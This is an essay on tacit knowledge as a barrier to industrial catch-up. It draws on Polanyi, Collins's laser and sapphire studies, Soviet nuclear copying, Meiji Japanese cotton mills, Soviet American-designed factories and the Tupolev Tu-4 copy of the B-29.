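# How fast states have absorbed foreign industrial know-how, and what it shows about tacit knowledge as a barrier

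## Tacit knowledge and how national catch-up tests it

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and perhaps cannot. Codified knowledge is recorded in drawings, manuals, patents, books or software. Every industry uses a mixture of the two, and the mixture matters most to outsiders, who can buy, copy or steal a drawing but find it harder to acquire what an experienced workforce knows. How much harder, and for how long, is disputed.

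Governments have often set out to master industries that foreigners had built, from cotton mills in Meiji Japan in the late nineteenth century to China's present effort to make lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips. They usually had money, capable engineers and determination but lacked the know-how. Catch-up is a latecomer's progress towards an industry's frontier, the best performance any producer has reached by a given date. Historians can often date the steps of a catch-up, so it offers a rough test of how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is.

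The same question has come up about artificial intelligence. If unwritten know-how holds back everyone who lacks it, even a very capable AI would be slow to act in the physical world, however many manuals it had read. A state with plenty of talent but no experience in an industry is about the closest historical parallel.

### Knowing more than one can say

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) started from skills: "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, or even while believing a wrong explanation. According to Polanyi, a skilled person attends to the whole performance and relies on the small muscular acts that make it up. If she turns her full attention to those acts, the performance fails.

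Polanyi answered two obvious objections. The first is that researchers can study a skill and identify some of its component movements. He agreed that this makes the knowledge less tacit and can help in training, but said that someone who has learned the fragments still has to find the knack of putting them together. The second is that people do teach skills. He replied that instruction always leaves a gap, which the pupil closes by her own intelligent effort, discovering something the teacher was unable to tell her.

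Polanyi thought this held in factories too. In a passage on cloth and steel from his 1958 book *Personal Knowledge*, he traced the efficiency of the labour and the quality of the product to an "unspecifiable know-how" (quoted in Beira, 2026, *Michael Polanyi and Technology*). Because efficiency and quality concern how well a mill runs, a mill without the know-how might still make cloth, though of poor quality and at a high price. That is a much smaller handicap than being unable to make cloth at all.

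### The laser laboratories

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge among physicists building the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running early in 1968, kept it secret for two years and announced it in 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he interviewed people at all of them and later at five laboratories in North America. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anybody who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

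Nobody Collins spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, though several had tried and there was a considerable literature by then. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Four of the twelve transfers he traced involved somebody moving for a long period. Twice he heard of attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device, and both attempts failed.

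Secrecy was part of the problem. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove you have done something but never enough for anyone else to do it. But openness did not solve the problem, because the people with working lasers did not know which features made them work. One laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which everyone at the time thought insignificant. In another case, the source laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One laboratory found the machining impossible, but a second British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked perfectly well. Collins estimated that if the laboratories had talked to each other, they could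 have saved perhaps six months and £2,000, as much as the most expensive set of equipment cost.

Collins himself accepted that a laboratory could reinvent the device without reading anything, and he noted that one British and one French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians on the later, more complicated version. He also said that he had picked a field unusually well suited to his argument, a new one in which nobody had learned the tricks as an apprentice. The teams he studied were small and could phone other laboratories for help. Their failures with the literature are therefore weak evidence of what a rich laboratory could have managed in five years if nobody would talk to it.

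A later case that Collins studied gives some idea of how long it can take to pass on tacit knowledge. A team at Moscow State University had measured how slowly sapphire crystals stop ringing once set vibrating, a property that matters for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. Western laboratories could not match the figures until the summer of 1999, about 20 years later, and Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributed at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998 and a Russian physicist spent a week in Glasgow, without success. The Russian returned the next June, and after another week of long days in the laboratory they matched the Moscow result, about a year after the first visit. The 20 years are a poor measure of difficulty, since the Western groups spent only some of them trying and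 the Cold War had kept the two sides apart.

In the same article, Collins described five kinds of knowledge that pass between scientists on such visits. The first is knowledge that people conceal, or leave out because a journal has no room for it. The second goes unmentioned because expert and learner pay attention to different things, so the learner never asks and the expert never thinks to explain. The third has to be pointed at or felt, and the fourth consists of habits that matter without anybody having noticed that they do. Only the fifth, such as a native speaker's ability to form acceptable sentences, might always be impossible to write down, and Collins said it played no major part in the sapphire case. Most of what held these physicists up, then, was knowledge that nobody had yet written down. Such knowledge can become ordinary when scientists understand the procedure better, when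 enough of them learn it from one another, or when somebody builds a machine that does the delicate part.

### Three things a barrier could be

People who call tacit knowledge a barrier may mean that it blocks outsiders, delays them, or only raises their costs. When the outsider is a state determined enough to spend heavily for years, some of these claims can be true while others are false.

If tacit knowledge blocks catch-up completely, a state that has only documents and finished examples will fail, however much it spends and however long it tries, until it gets access to people who have done the work. One clear case of success without such access would refute this form of the claim.

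Suppose instead that a lack of tacit knowledge delays a state. The state still acquires the know-how, but late, because its engineers have to make their mistakes in sequence. They learn from each failure what to try next, so extra money saves little time. States that had teachers should then acquire the know-how years sooner than states that had none.

If tacit knowledge only raises costs, a determined state should develop an industry about as quickly as a well-informed one. The determined state will run many trials at once, scrap a great deal of material and pay foreign engineers several times their old salaries.

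Whether a barrier is a delay or only a cost depends on whether spending more money would save time, which is hard to tell in practice. The laboratory that struggled with its electrodes lost both six months and £2,000; a richer one might have tried three kinds of electrode side by side and lost only the money. A high enough cost may keep out a firm that has to make a profit, but a government that wants the industry badly enough can pay it.

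### The case for a strong barrier

*Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) quotes the strong claim as put by Ashton Carter, a former US Secretary of Defense, and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." They had military technology in mind and saw tacit knowledge as a way for the leader to keep its edge. The argument is roughly that the people who make an advanced product hold the know-how that decides whether it works, while espionage, purchased blueprints and captured examples supply everything else. On this view, the latecomer must recreate that know-how by trial and error, much as the leader did, and saves little time by coming second.

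The best historical support for tacit knowledge as a barrier comes from *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995), which argued that later nuclear states had partly to reinvent the weapon. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American laboratory at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were among the most sophisticated in Europe, and Stalin gave the work top priority. Yet according to MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the copy took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken over the original. Britain also began by copying, and several of its scientists had worked on the American project, but it too took longer than the Americans had and finished with a significantly different design. In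 a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that both programmes were more like reinvention than simple copying.

The Soviet and British cases are good evidence that a blueprint is not enough, but poor evidence that a lack of tacit knowledge blocks a state, since both states succeeded. The four Soviet years also include the massive effort of producing plutonium in an economy wrecked by war, which no blueprint could have spared the country. MacKenzie and Spinardi name both this effort and the missing skills as causes, but do not divide the years between them. Britain had people with first-hand experience, which is what the laser laboratories needed, but it was still slow. Perhaps a few scientists could not carry the know-how of a project that employed thousands, or perhaps plant and money set the pace; the dates fit either explanation. MacKenzie and Spinardi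 also conceded that a latecomer learns something about how hard the task is from earlier programmes, and that relevant skills can come from neighbouring industries.

In a more recent version of the argument, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. They contrast Imperial Germany, which built a battleship comparable to the British *Dreadnought*, with present-day China, which in their account struggled to bring its jet fighters up to American standards. This challenges the older idea of an advantage of backwardness, the gain a latecomer has from adopting what others have already developed. If they are right, catch-up should have become slower over the past century, at least in the most complex products.

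### Four dates and three facts

Disputes about how fast a state caught up are often about which date to count to. Four dates are worth recording for any programme. The start is when a state or firm commits people and money to the task. The first working unit is the first copy or equivalent that functions, whatever its cost or reliability. Volume production begins when output is regular and of usable quality and cost. Parity comes when the latecomer's product equals the best available at that time, which has usually improved since the programme began.

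The four can be far apart, as an invented example shows. A country decides to make industrial compressors, which engineers judge by how many hours they run between overhauls.

| Date | Year | The country's compressor | Best compressor anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | none | 2,000 hours |
| First working unit | 2 | 50 hours | 2,500 hours |
| Volume production | 7 | 2,000 hours | 4,000 hours |
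| Parity | 24 | 12,000 hours | 12,000 hours |

How much tacit knowledge seems to matter depends on when someone looks at a country's progress. A visitor in year 2 would see a running compressor and conclude that tacit knowledge hardly matters. By year 7 the country has done what it set out to do, but its product is half as good as the best. In year 20 it is still behind after two decades of trying, and a visitor might well conclude that tacit knowledge matters enormously.

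The lag is a different measure, the number of years between the leader's first delivery of a product and the latecomer's first delivery of an equivalent. If the leader first sold the 2,000-hour compressor two years before the programme began, and the country delivers its own in year 7, the lag is nine years, including the two before the country started trying.

The start date is the least certain of the four dates. Soviet intelligence learned of Western work on the bomb in September 1941, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi. The Soviet programme took about eight years to produce its first working unit if counted from then, but four if counted from Fuchs's description.

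A historian cannot tell from dates alone why a state caught up quickly or slowly, and also needs to know what expertise the state already had, how the know-how arrived and what else delayed the programme. A country with a related industry has more absorptive capacity, which is the ability, built on earlier knowledge, to recognise, take in and use knowledge from outside. Even among the laser laboratories, Collins found that the number of visits a group needed depended partly on the expertise it already had. Engineers who have only a finished example to take apart are in a different position from those whose foreign supplier trains them under contract, or who work beside people hired from the leading firm. An export ban, a shortage of good steel or a change in ministry policy can each add years, and a historian who has only the dates may wrongly attribute all these delays to tacit knowledge.

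## Foreign experts and turnkey factories in Meiji Japan and the early Soviet Union

Japan under the Meiji emperor (1868–1912) and the Soviet Union under its First Five-Year Plan (1928–32) could buy the industries they wanted instead of stealing them. British firms sold Japan spinning machines, American firms sold the Soviet Union designs for entire factories, and both governments hired foreigners to show their people what to do. If a latecomer lacked only access to experienced people, these programmes should have gone quickly. Some parts did, but Japanese mills spun more cotton yarn than the country imported only after more than a decade of government effort.

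### A decade of failing mills

In 1865 the domain of Satsuma, in the far south of Japan, sent a mission to England that asked the machine-makers Platt Brothers of Oldham for help, and Japan's first mechanised cotton mill opened in 1867. Volume production took much longer. From 1878 the Meiji government built model mills. It also bought British machinery and resold it to private owners at a subsidised price with easy loans. Domestic output stayed negligible until 1885 and did not exceed imports until 1890.

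Braguinsky (2015), in *Knowledge Diffusion and Industry Growth*, identified who made the technical decisions at most cotton mills of the period. The government relied heavily on one adviser, Masatatsu Ishikawa, who had studied at Nagasaki when it was the only port open to Western trade. He read Dutch but apparently never learned English, and he had no training in cotton spinning. When he needed to understand an English document on the subject, the translation took a year. Ishikawa or his close associates set up ten of the seventeen government-backed mills that opened between 1882 and 1885.

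Braguinsky compared Ishikawa's mills with the other government-backed ones, using monthly returns for 1883 to 1886. Ishikawa's mills produced about 25 per cent less yarn per spindle and 10 per cent less per worker. Most of them ran on water power, which restricted where they could be built and left them short of power in some seasons, although both early Satsuma mills had used steam.

These gaps are too small to explain a failed decade, since the mills that Ishikawa did not advise also failed to displace imports. Nearly all were small, at about 2,000 spindles, and they used machines from William Higgins and Sons, which Ishikawa had recommended. The rollers in those machines suited the medium-length fibres of American cotton and handled short Japanese fibres badly. This hardly counts as tacit knowledge, because a competent machine-maker could have explained the problem in a letter. The mills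 also had no tariff protection. With a high tariff they might have passed for a modest success, but treaties imposed by the Western powers prevented Japan from setting its own import duties, as Atsumi and Bernhofen (2011) recount in *The effects of the unequal treaties on normative, economic and institutional changes*.

### The Osaka Spinning Company

Eiichi Shibusawa, a banker, began planning a private mill in 1879 and looked for an engineer first. He recruited Takeo Yamanobe, a family acquaintance in his twenties who was studying insurance in London, and had him switch to mechanical engineering. Yamanobe attended classes for a few months, then spent less than a year working ordinary shifts alongside the spinners at a Blackburn mill. He was back in Japan by July 1880, but then spent most of a year touring sites with Ishikawa in search of water power before the company settled on steam.

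Yamanobe got Platt Brothers to adapt their machines to short fibres and brought over William Nield, a veteran Platt engineer, to guide the assembly. One of the young Japanese who assisted Nield recalled that people with "half-baked knowledge" had directed the assembly of the earlier mills, and that doing it properly made a huge difference. The Osaka Spinning Company began operating in 1883 and was soon the only profitable firm in the industry. By 1886 it had over 30,000 spindles and made 46 per cent of the country's yarn.

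Shibusawa went from a plan to a working mill in Osaka in about four years, and most of the unwritten know-how came from one man's months in Lancashire and one visiting engineer. The industry lost a decade mainly because the people running the other mills had not gone to get this knowledge, not because it took that long to acquire. But the Osaka mill also had far more capital than the government's mills, and its size contributed to its success.

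The government withdrew its support in 1886, and the number of firms roughly quadrupled by 1898. Braguinsky traced the know-how of 73 of the 93 firms that had operated by then to a named individual. Thirty-six firms drew on engineers with formal training, most of whom had also spent time in England, and 21 drew on Ishikawa, his associates or his apprentices.

Trained engineers mattered most when a new technique called for judgement. Around 1887, three engineers in England for training and to order machines chose a newer type of spinning machine, the ring frame. Almost every later mill copied the order. Blending imported Indian and American cotton was harder to copy. In 1893, mills with college-educated engineers used more than twice the proportion of Indian and American cotton that other mills did, and were more productive and profitable. They also used fewer spindles per worker, though a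 later summary of Braguinsky's work reports the opposite.

By 1898 the productivity gap had closed. The industry association had passed on good practice, and competition had removed some of the weaker firms. The trained men may have gone to the better-financed companies, in which case the 1893 figures exaggerate their contribution. Still, the lack of trained people seems to have delayed mills by some years rather than handicapped them permanently. Braguinsky found the same dependence on people elsewhere, for instance in the American dye industry, which had German patents but needed German chemists.

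### Counting technical books

Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, credited Japan's success to codified knowledge. They searched library catalogues for books on industry, agriculture, commerce and applied science in 33 languages. In 1870, 84 per cent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, while 71 books were in Arabic.

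Translators could at first do little to help Japanese readers because Japanese had no words for most of the new machinery, and two translators might invent different words for the same thing. Soon after American warships arrived in 1853, the shogun's government, which the Meiji government later replaced, founded an Institute of Barbarian Books to compile dictionaries. Its translators made new terms out of Chinese characters that educated Japanese already knew, so that "telegraph" became *denshin*, or "electric message". An English–Japanese dictionary came out in 1862, and a much larger one with many technical terms followed in 1871. Japanese had been gaining about 100 new words a year, and after the second dictionary it gained more than 1,000.

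The state also paid for much of the translation, since a private publisher could not stop rivals from paraphrasing a translated book. Government employees made up 74 per cent of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885. The number of Japanese technical books in the national library rose from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890. Only English and French had more technical books in 1870 than Japanese had in 1890.

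To test whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues needed to know which industries had most to learn from them. They collected 460 English-language manuals, covering the main traded industries, and compared their wording with summaries of the British patents issued between 1780 and 1852. Each text became a list of word weights, in which words common to all the texts counted for little. An industry's British Patent Relevance is the cosine of the angle between its list and the patents' list, treated as vectors:

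BPR = (P · M) / (‖P‖ ‖M‖)

Here P stands for the patents and M for the industry's manuals. The score is 1 if both use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common. Textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, while tea, spices and lead scored about 0.01 or less. The score does not depend on what the Japanese chose to translate, so it cannot simply reflect the industries that the government favoured.

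They then compared the scores with the growth of exports between the early 1880s and the late 1900s. In Japan, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster, and productivity 1.2 points faster, in industries whose score was one standard deviation higher. In the other 36 regions taken together, the higher-scoring industries grew more slowly. The relationship in Japan was negative between 1875 and 1880, when there were few books to read, and clearly positive by 1895.

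The comparison with other countries is less clear than it first appears. In regions that did not speak English, French, German or Italian, the higher-scoring industries fell behind by 7 points a year. In regions that spoke one of these languages, where people had long had the books, these industries did 7.8 points better than that, a net advantage of under one point a year, against 12 in Japan. Juhász and colleagues reply that Japan started late and had more to learn. But Japan could equally have had advantages besides its books.

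Timing cannot settle this, because the surge in publishing coincided with the first cohorts of Japanese engineers and, in cotton, with the arrival of private firms. The result holds when textiles are excluded, so the cotton mills alone do not explain it. Juhász and colleagues argue only that access to technical books was necessary, not that it was sufficient. China went from about 1,000 technical books in 1950 to over 30,000 by the early 1960s, but its growth did not pick up lastingly until after 1976.

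### People or books

Braguinsky credits people for the differences in performance between mills in one industry. All the mills had access to the same Japanese manuals, so the manuals cannot explain why some did better than others. Juhász and colleagues credit books, but they compared whole industries, and their figures average the good and bad mills together.

Many of the people Braguinsky credits had themselves learned from books. Most of the leading mill engineers had graduated from the Imperial College of Engineering, which opened in the early 1870s under the Scottish engineer Henry Dyer. Its students read standard British manuals and spent long periods working in mines and companies. The reading, the practical work or the later visit to England might have set a graduate apart from Ishikawa, but neither study separates their effects.

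But the college taught in English, so its graduates did not need Japanese translations. If the translations helped the cotton industry, it was probably by reaching owners, foremen and workers. Several large mills ran schools for their male workers, with textbooks based largely on translated Platt Brothers catalogues and instructions.

Both studies discuss Ishikawa and the English document. Juhász and colleagues use the year he spent waiting to show how much the lack of translations slowed Japan down. Braguinsky's account of the mills he later designed shows that reading about spinning did not make him a spinning engineer. These findings are compatible, because mills without trained engineers did not do as well as the others as soon as the manuals appeared. They were behind in 1893 and had caught up in productivity by 1898. Trained people seem to have saved a mill some years of trial and error,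 or of waiting for others to find the answer.

### The hired foreigners

Japan also acquired know-how by hiring foreigners. A purchasing agent for the shogun's government had advised buying a live machine, by which he meant a foreign instructor, as well as "a dead machine". According to Juhász and colleagues, the Japanese government hired 2,400 foreigners, who worked a total of 9,506 person-years. Over half of that time was spent in schools and colleges or in the ministries that built railways, telegraphs and other networks. In 1876, the foreigners' pay was about 2 per cent of all government spending.

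Uemura (2008), *Salaries of Oyatoi (Japan's Foreign Employees) in Early Meiji*, traced 2,936 foreign employees by combining two registers that also covered private employers. The 2,690 hired by 1890, 42 per cent of them British, stayed for about three years on average and earned about 180 yen a month. Their total pay came to nearly 20 million yen. The largest group was skilled workmen, a category of 992 people that also included some cooks and entertainers. There were 585 teachers and 380 engineers.

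Uemura defined the skilled workmen by abilities that are hard to codify and that people learn on the job by watching and copying. These workmen, the largest group of foreigners, had therefore come to supply something very like tacit knowledge, but their numbers were the first to shrink. Their share of the foreign workforce fell from 1880, and by 1883 the engineers' share had overtaken it. The exact date is uncertain because Uemura's registers become patchy after 1880. The workmen's early decline is the opposite of what one would expect if manual skills were the hardest to pass on.

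The Meiji government kept foreign experts under Japanese management and replaced them with trained Japanese as soon as possible, according to *The oyatoi gaikokujin and the Modernization of the Educational System*. This is probably why the experts spent so much of their time teaching.

### American factories for the First Five-Year Plan

The Soviet government wanted whole industries within a few years, and it bought the designs for them in the United States. In May 1929 it signed a contract with the firm of Albert Kahn, a Detroit architect who designed factories for Henry Ford. The contract was for a single plant at Stalingrad, to make 40,000 tractors a year (Weatherhead Center, *Soviet Planning Praxis*). From 1930 to 1932 Kahn's firm was consulting architect for all industrial construction in the country (University of Michigan, *Built in the U.S.S.R. by Detroit*). About a dozen of the factories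 were designed in Detroit, and the rest in a special Moscow office with 1,500 draughtsmen (Buck-Morss 2015, *Culture for the Masses*).

Ford signed a separate agreement on 31 May 1929 for a car plant at Nizhny Novgorod, a city on the Volga later renamed Gorky. The government built Magnitogorsk, in the Urals, to produce steel. American Heritage's *How America Helped Build Soviet Machine* describes the aim as re-creating the mills of Gary, Indiana.

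American firms did most of the design for these plants and American engineers directed some of the building, but Soviet managers were in charge when production began. The plants were therefore not quite turnkey, since a foreign contractor designs, builds and starts up a turnkey plant for the owner.

| | Stalingrad tractor plant | Gorky car plant |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | May 1929, with Kahn | 31 May 1929, with Ford |
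| Plant declared finished | June 1930 | November 1931 |
| First output | mid-1930, a few made by hand | 1932 |
| Planned yearly output | 40,000, later 50,000 | 100,000, later 140,000 |

### Stalingrad

Construction of the Stalingrad plant went quickly. The agency responsible had never built anything like it, so an American engineer named Calder ran the work. The Americans had allowed 375 days for the foundry, but it took 191. The forge and the assembly shop also took less time than the Americans had estimated. Young communist volunteers laid a floor in hard frost although, by their own account, nobody knew how to do it. Extra labour and effort could evidently make up for inexperience in this kind of work.

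The Stalingrad tractor plant opened in June 1930. In his congratulatory message, *Tractor Works, Stalingrad* (1930), Stalin looked forward to 50,000 tractors a year. Managers had planned to build 2,000 from July to September. The plant produced about forty, and each broke down after some seventy hours of work, according to *Factory Troubles in Russia*, a dispatch by the *Observer*'s Moscow correspondent in the Papers Past archive.

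The main reason was that the plant had opened before it was equipped. On 1 May 1930 it had about a quarter of the machinery it needed. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had moved the opening forward by a year, and managers wanted tractors to show at a party congress. They ordered workers to make 25 by hand in the tool shop, which should have been making equipment for the rest of the factory. The workers finished four, which proved useless, and ruined many of the fine tools. When the forge finally started, 80 per cent of what it made was scrap.

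The shortage at Stalingrad was of machines rather than experienced people. The *Observer* dispatch describes 200 highly paid American specialists there with nothing to do, because managers had hired them before the machines arrived. Some Soviet engineers resented them, and the administration kept moving them between departments. Visits from experts had rescued the laser laboratories that Harry Collins studied, but those laboratories already had equipment for the experts to fix.

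The plant also had trouble getting usable steel from outside. It needed 260 shapes and sizes, but the local steelworks agreed to supply only 103. The steelworks was not used to precise dimensions either, and the tractor plant's director said he dared not put some of the metal under the presses for fear of breaking them. The repair shop had to cut down oversized bars on its large lathes to keep the assembly line going, and the line still moved for only about a third of the working day. The American advisers at the tractor plant could do little about this because the steelworks had not yet learned to roll steel accurately.

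The director, V. I. Ivanov, told his staff that the more scrap they made at the start, the better and sooner they would work later. That can be true when workers can see what went wrong and correct it. At Stalingrad nobody had time to analyse the faults, and managers sent rejected parts to the assembly line because there were no others. By December 1930 over 90 per cent of the main equipment was in place, but the tool and repair shops were still short of equipment. Living conditions were also poor, and that November sewage got into the water supply and started an epidemic.

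Most of the first year's trouble came from the political timetable and the suppliers. The factory opened with a quarter of its machinery, and it took no expertise to see that it wasn't ready. Lack of know-how caused some of the delay, since experienced managers would have fitted out the tool shop first and experienced workers would have made less scrap.

Tractors then had to be kept running on the farms. At the start of the 1932 harvest, over 100,000 Soviet tractors were waiting for repair and spare parts were scarce, according to Commercial Motor's *New Light on the Soviet Industry*.

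### Gorky

No government in this period obtained a fuller transfer of know-how than the Soviet Union did from Ford. The Henry Ford's *Assembly Line at Ford Motor Company Moscow Plant, 1930* records that the company provided detailed drawings of the buildings and equipment and sent engineers and foremen to oversee construction and start-up. Some 200 Soviet workers trained in the United States, according to People's World. In return, the Soviet Union agreed to buy 72,000 unassembled cars and trucks with spare parts, worth about $30 million, according to *Ford signs agreement with Soviet Union*. Time's *Ford & Soviet* gives the planned capacity as 100,000 cars a year.

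The government hired another American firm, the Austin Company, to help with construction. Soviet versions of Ford's Model A car and AA truck began coming off the line in 1932, according to RFE/RL's *History Of The Volga*, roughly three years after the contract. Osaka's spinning mill, a far simpler factory, had taken about four years from the first plan.

Most of the recorded obstacles were problems with supply, administration and labour turnover, not with knowing how to build a car. *Building the "Soviet Detroit"* (1990) draws on complaints that appeared month after month in Soviet newspapers about missing materials, late imports and bad roads. Two state agencies quarrelled over the building contract, and factories that were supposed to train workers for the plant delayed doing so. Workers also kept leaving. Americans who took jobs in the Soviet Union in these years agreed that people constantly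 changed employers in search of food and better housing. Ford foremen could teach workers to run the machines, but they had to train a replacement whenever one left.

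## The Soviet copy of the B-29 bomber

Soviet engineers copied the B-29 Superfortress, the most advanced American bomber of the Second World War, by reverse engineering, which means working out how to make something by examining a finished example. They had three of the aircraft, which American crews had landed on Soviet territory in 1944, but no help like the drawings, engineers and foremen that Ford had given the Soviet Union. Their copy, the Tupolev Tu-4, first flew in May 1947.

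### Three bombers in the Far East

The United States sent the Soviet Union fighters and medium bombers under Lend-Lease, its programme of wartime aid, but refused every request for B-29s. On 29 July 1944, a B-29 named *Ramp Tramp* made an emergency landing at Vladivostok while returning from a raid on Manchuria. Two more landed in November, and a fourth crashed after its crew baled out. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft.

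A naval test pilot, Semyon Reidel, studied manuals from the bombers, relabelled the switches using a dictionary and flew *Ramp Tramp* in January 1945, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*. The navy sent Moscow an enthusiastic report on the pressurised cabins, remote-controlled guns, radar and supercharged engines, none of which Soviet industry could then match.

The Soviet air force had as many as 15,000 aircraft by the spring of 1945, but by one estimate only 32 serviceable four-engined bombers. The designer Andrei Tupolev was working on a new one, Project 64. According to *Carbon Copy Bomber* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009), it was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. On 22 June 1945 Stalin cancelled it and ordered an exact copy of the B-29 within two years. Tupolev thought this foolhardy, because he expected his own design to fly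 further and carry more.

Tupolev's staff took one bomber apart in a Moscow hangar, kept a second on the ground for reference and sent a third, *Ramp Tramp*, for flight tests and crew training. They also had the manuals, and Soviet intelligence had been collecting photographs and stolen technical papers on the B-29 since at least 1942. *Tu-4 BULL*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists, mentions a defector's claim that the Soviet Union had partial blueprints by 1943. If that is true, the engineers had more than the aircraft to work from, though nobody seems to have recorded how they used the blueprints.

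### Measuring and drawing

Engineers removed the components one at a time, then numbered, weighed, measured and photographed each one, analysed its material and passed it to a team that had to reproduce it. Published accounts disagree about the number of drawings. Warfare History Network gives 105,000, whereas Smithsonian magazine gives 40,000, made by a thousand draughtsmen, for 105,000 parts.

The figure almost certainly counts parts. It comes from a 12-year investigation by the US National Air and Space Museum with Russian historians. CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, which covered the presentation of the findings in 2001, has the same two numbers. That report is not an independent check, but it makes a misprint in the magazine unlikely. One drawing can also show several parts, so there were probably fewer drawings than parts.

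The work involved 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and research institutes. Tupolev had little authority over most of them, so he arranged for each ministry to name an official, often a deputy minister, who had to explain any late or faulty part to Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's feared security chief. A dispatcher filled in four cards for every part on order, and a timetable covered a wall of Tupolev's offices. Stalin had already dismissed the wartime head of the aircraft industry and the commander of the air force for failing to provide a long-range bomber, so the officials knew they could be punished if they failed.

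The historian Von Hardesty told CBS News that the engineers finished the design work in the first year and the factories produced aircraft in the second. The first Tu-4 left the Kazan factory on 28 February 1947 and flew on 19 May, about a month before the two years were up.

### Why Stalin wanted an exact copy

Stalin forbade changes because a change to one part would force changes to others, and the delays would multiply. Tupolev enforced the rule on suppliers who wanted to substitute their own products.

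Because the rule was to copy everything, Tupolev's team also avoided the problem that Collins's laser laboratories had faced, of not knowing which features mattered. The team wasted some effort on features that did not matter, reproducing a repair patch on the fuselage and the exact colour of the interior paint. Leonid Kerber, an engineer on the project, later told Smithsonian magazine that copying such details protected the team from accusations that it had ignored Stalin's order.

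But the method works only for parts that a factory can actually reproduce, and Soviet factories could not reproduce all of them.

### Metal, rubber and plastic

The standard thickness of the B-29's aluminium skin was 1/16 of an inch, or 1.5875 mm. Soviet mills rolled sheet in metric thicknesses and could not match it. Using the nearest metric size, 1.5 mm, everywhere would have been risky, since it is 5.5 per cent thinner and might fail where Boeing had left little strength to spare. Covering the bomber in 1.8 mm sheet, which is 13 per cent heavier, would have reduced its range.

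Engineers therefore calculated how strong each part had to be and chose a thickness to suit, between 0.8 and 1.8 mm. They also accepted smaller safety margins than Soviet rules normally required. The prototype weighed about 340 kg, or roughly 1 per cent, more than a B-29. Despite the order, the engineers had in effect redone some of Boeing's design work, but they needed only standard calculations that any good engineering school taught.

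The materials were harder to copy. Chemical analysis shows what an alloy contains but not how the maker heated, rolled and cooled it, which also affects its strength. Soviet factories had to alter their usual methods to suit the new metals. Plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were especially difficult, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. An amateur account in the Cold War Museum's *Contributed Short Stories* adds that pilots complained that the copied nose's Plexiglas panels, which curved in two directions, distorted their view.

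Soviet industry could not make the B-29's large tyres, so agents bought them from war-surplus dealers in the West. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* recounts that in 1946 the government even tried to buy B-29 wheels, tyres and brakes openly. Evidently, having a tyre to examine was not enough to copy it, though it is unclear whether the factories lacked the skill or just big enough moulds.

### Engines, guns and electronics

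Tupolev used a Soviet engine in the Tu-4, the 2,300-horsepower ASh-73TK, instead of trying to copy the B-29's 2,200-horsepower Wright engine. Its designer, Arkady Shvetsov, had been developing an 18-cylinder engine similar to the Wright since the late 1930s. An early version failed when connecting rods cracked and exhaust valves burned through. A later version passed its official tests in 1942, but no factory had room to produce it. The ASh-73TK was descended from that version.

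Shvetsov did copy the American turbochargers, which use exhaust to drive a compressor so that the engine keeps its power in the thin air at high altitude. FAS adds that the Soviet engine also kept the American engine's heat-resistant bearings and its magnetos, which supply the current for the spark plugs.

A team under I. I. Toropov reproduced the B-29's gun system, which had looked like the biggest obstacle and which Western observers believed was beyond Soviet industry. Even Tupolev was amazed. The gunners sat inside the pressurised cabin, some distance from their guns. When a gunner aimed his sight, electrical signals turned the turrets to match, and an analogue computer corrected the aim. Electrical equipment may be easier to copy than it looks, because an engineer can trace the wires and measure what each component does, whereas the temperature at which a factory cured a tyre can't be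 traced in this way.

The team then replaced the American machine guns with Soviet 23 mm cannon and swapped the radio for a newer American model known from Lend-Lease bombers. It also had to change the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft, since the American version was useless to the Soviet air force.

### From first flight to service

In November 1946 a German newspaper reported that the Soviets were copying the B-29, but most aviation experts dismissed the story because they thought Soviet industry was too backward. When three Tu-4s flew over an air show near Moscow in August 1947, Western observers first took them for the interned B-29s. They changed their minds when a fourth aircraft appeared, a passenger version that used the wings and tail of the bomber Tupolev had taken apart.

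The first Tu-4s were far from ready for service. Thousands of workers at Kazan had to learn new skills to build them. During official acceptance tests of the first 20 aircraft, engines overheated and caught fire, propellers ran out of control, de-icing equipment failed and the landing gear sometimes would not extend. During one engine fire, nine of the eleven crew parachuted out before the flames died and the pilot landed safely. Tests continued through 1949, the year the bomber entered large-scale service.

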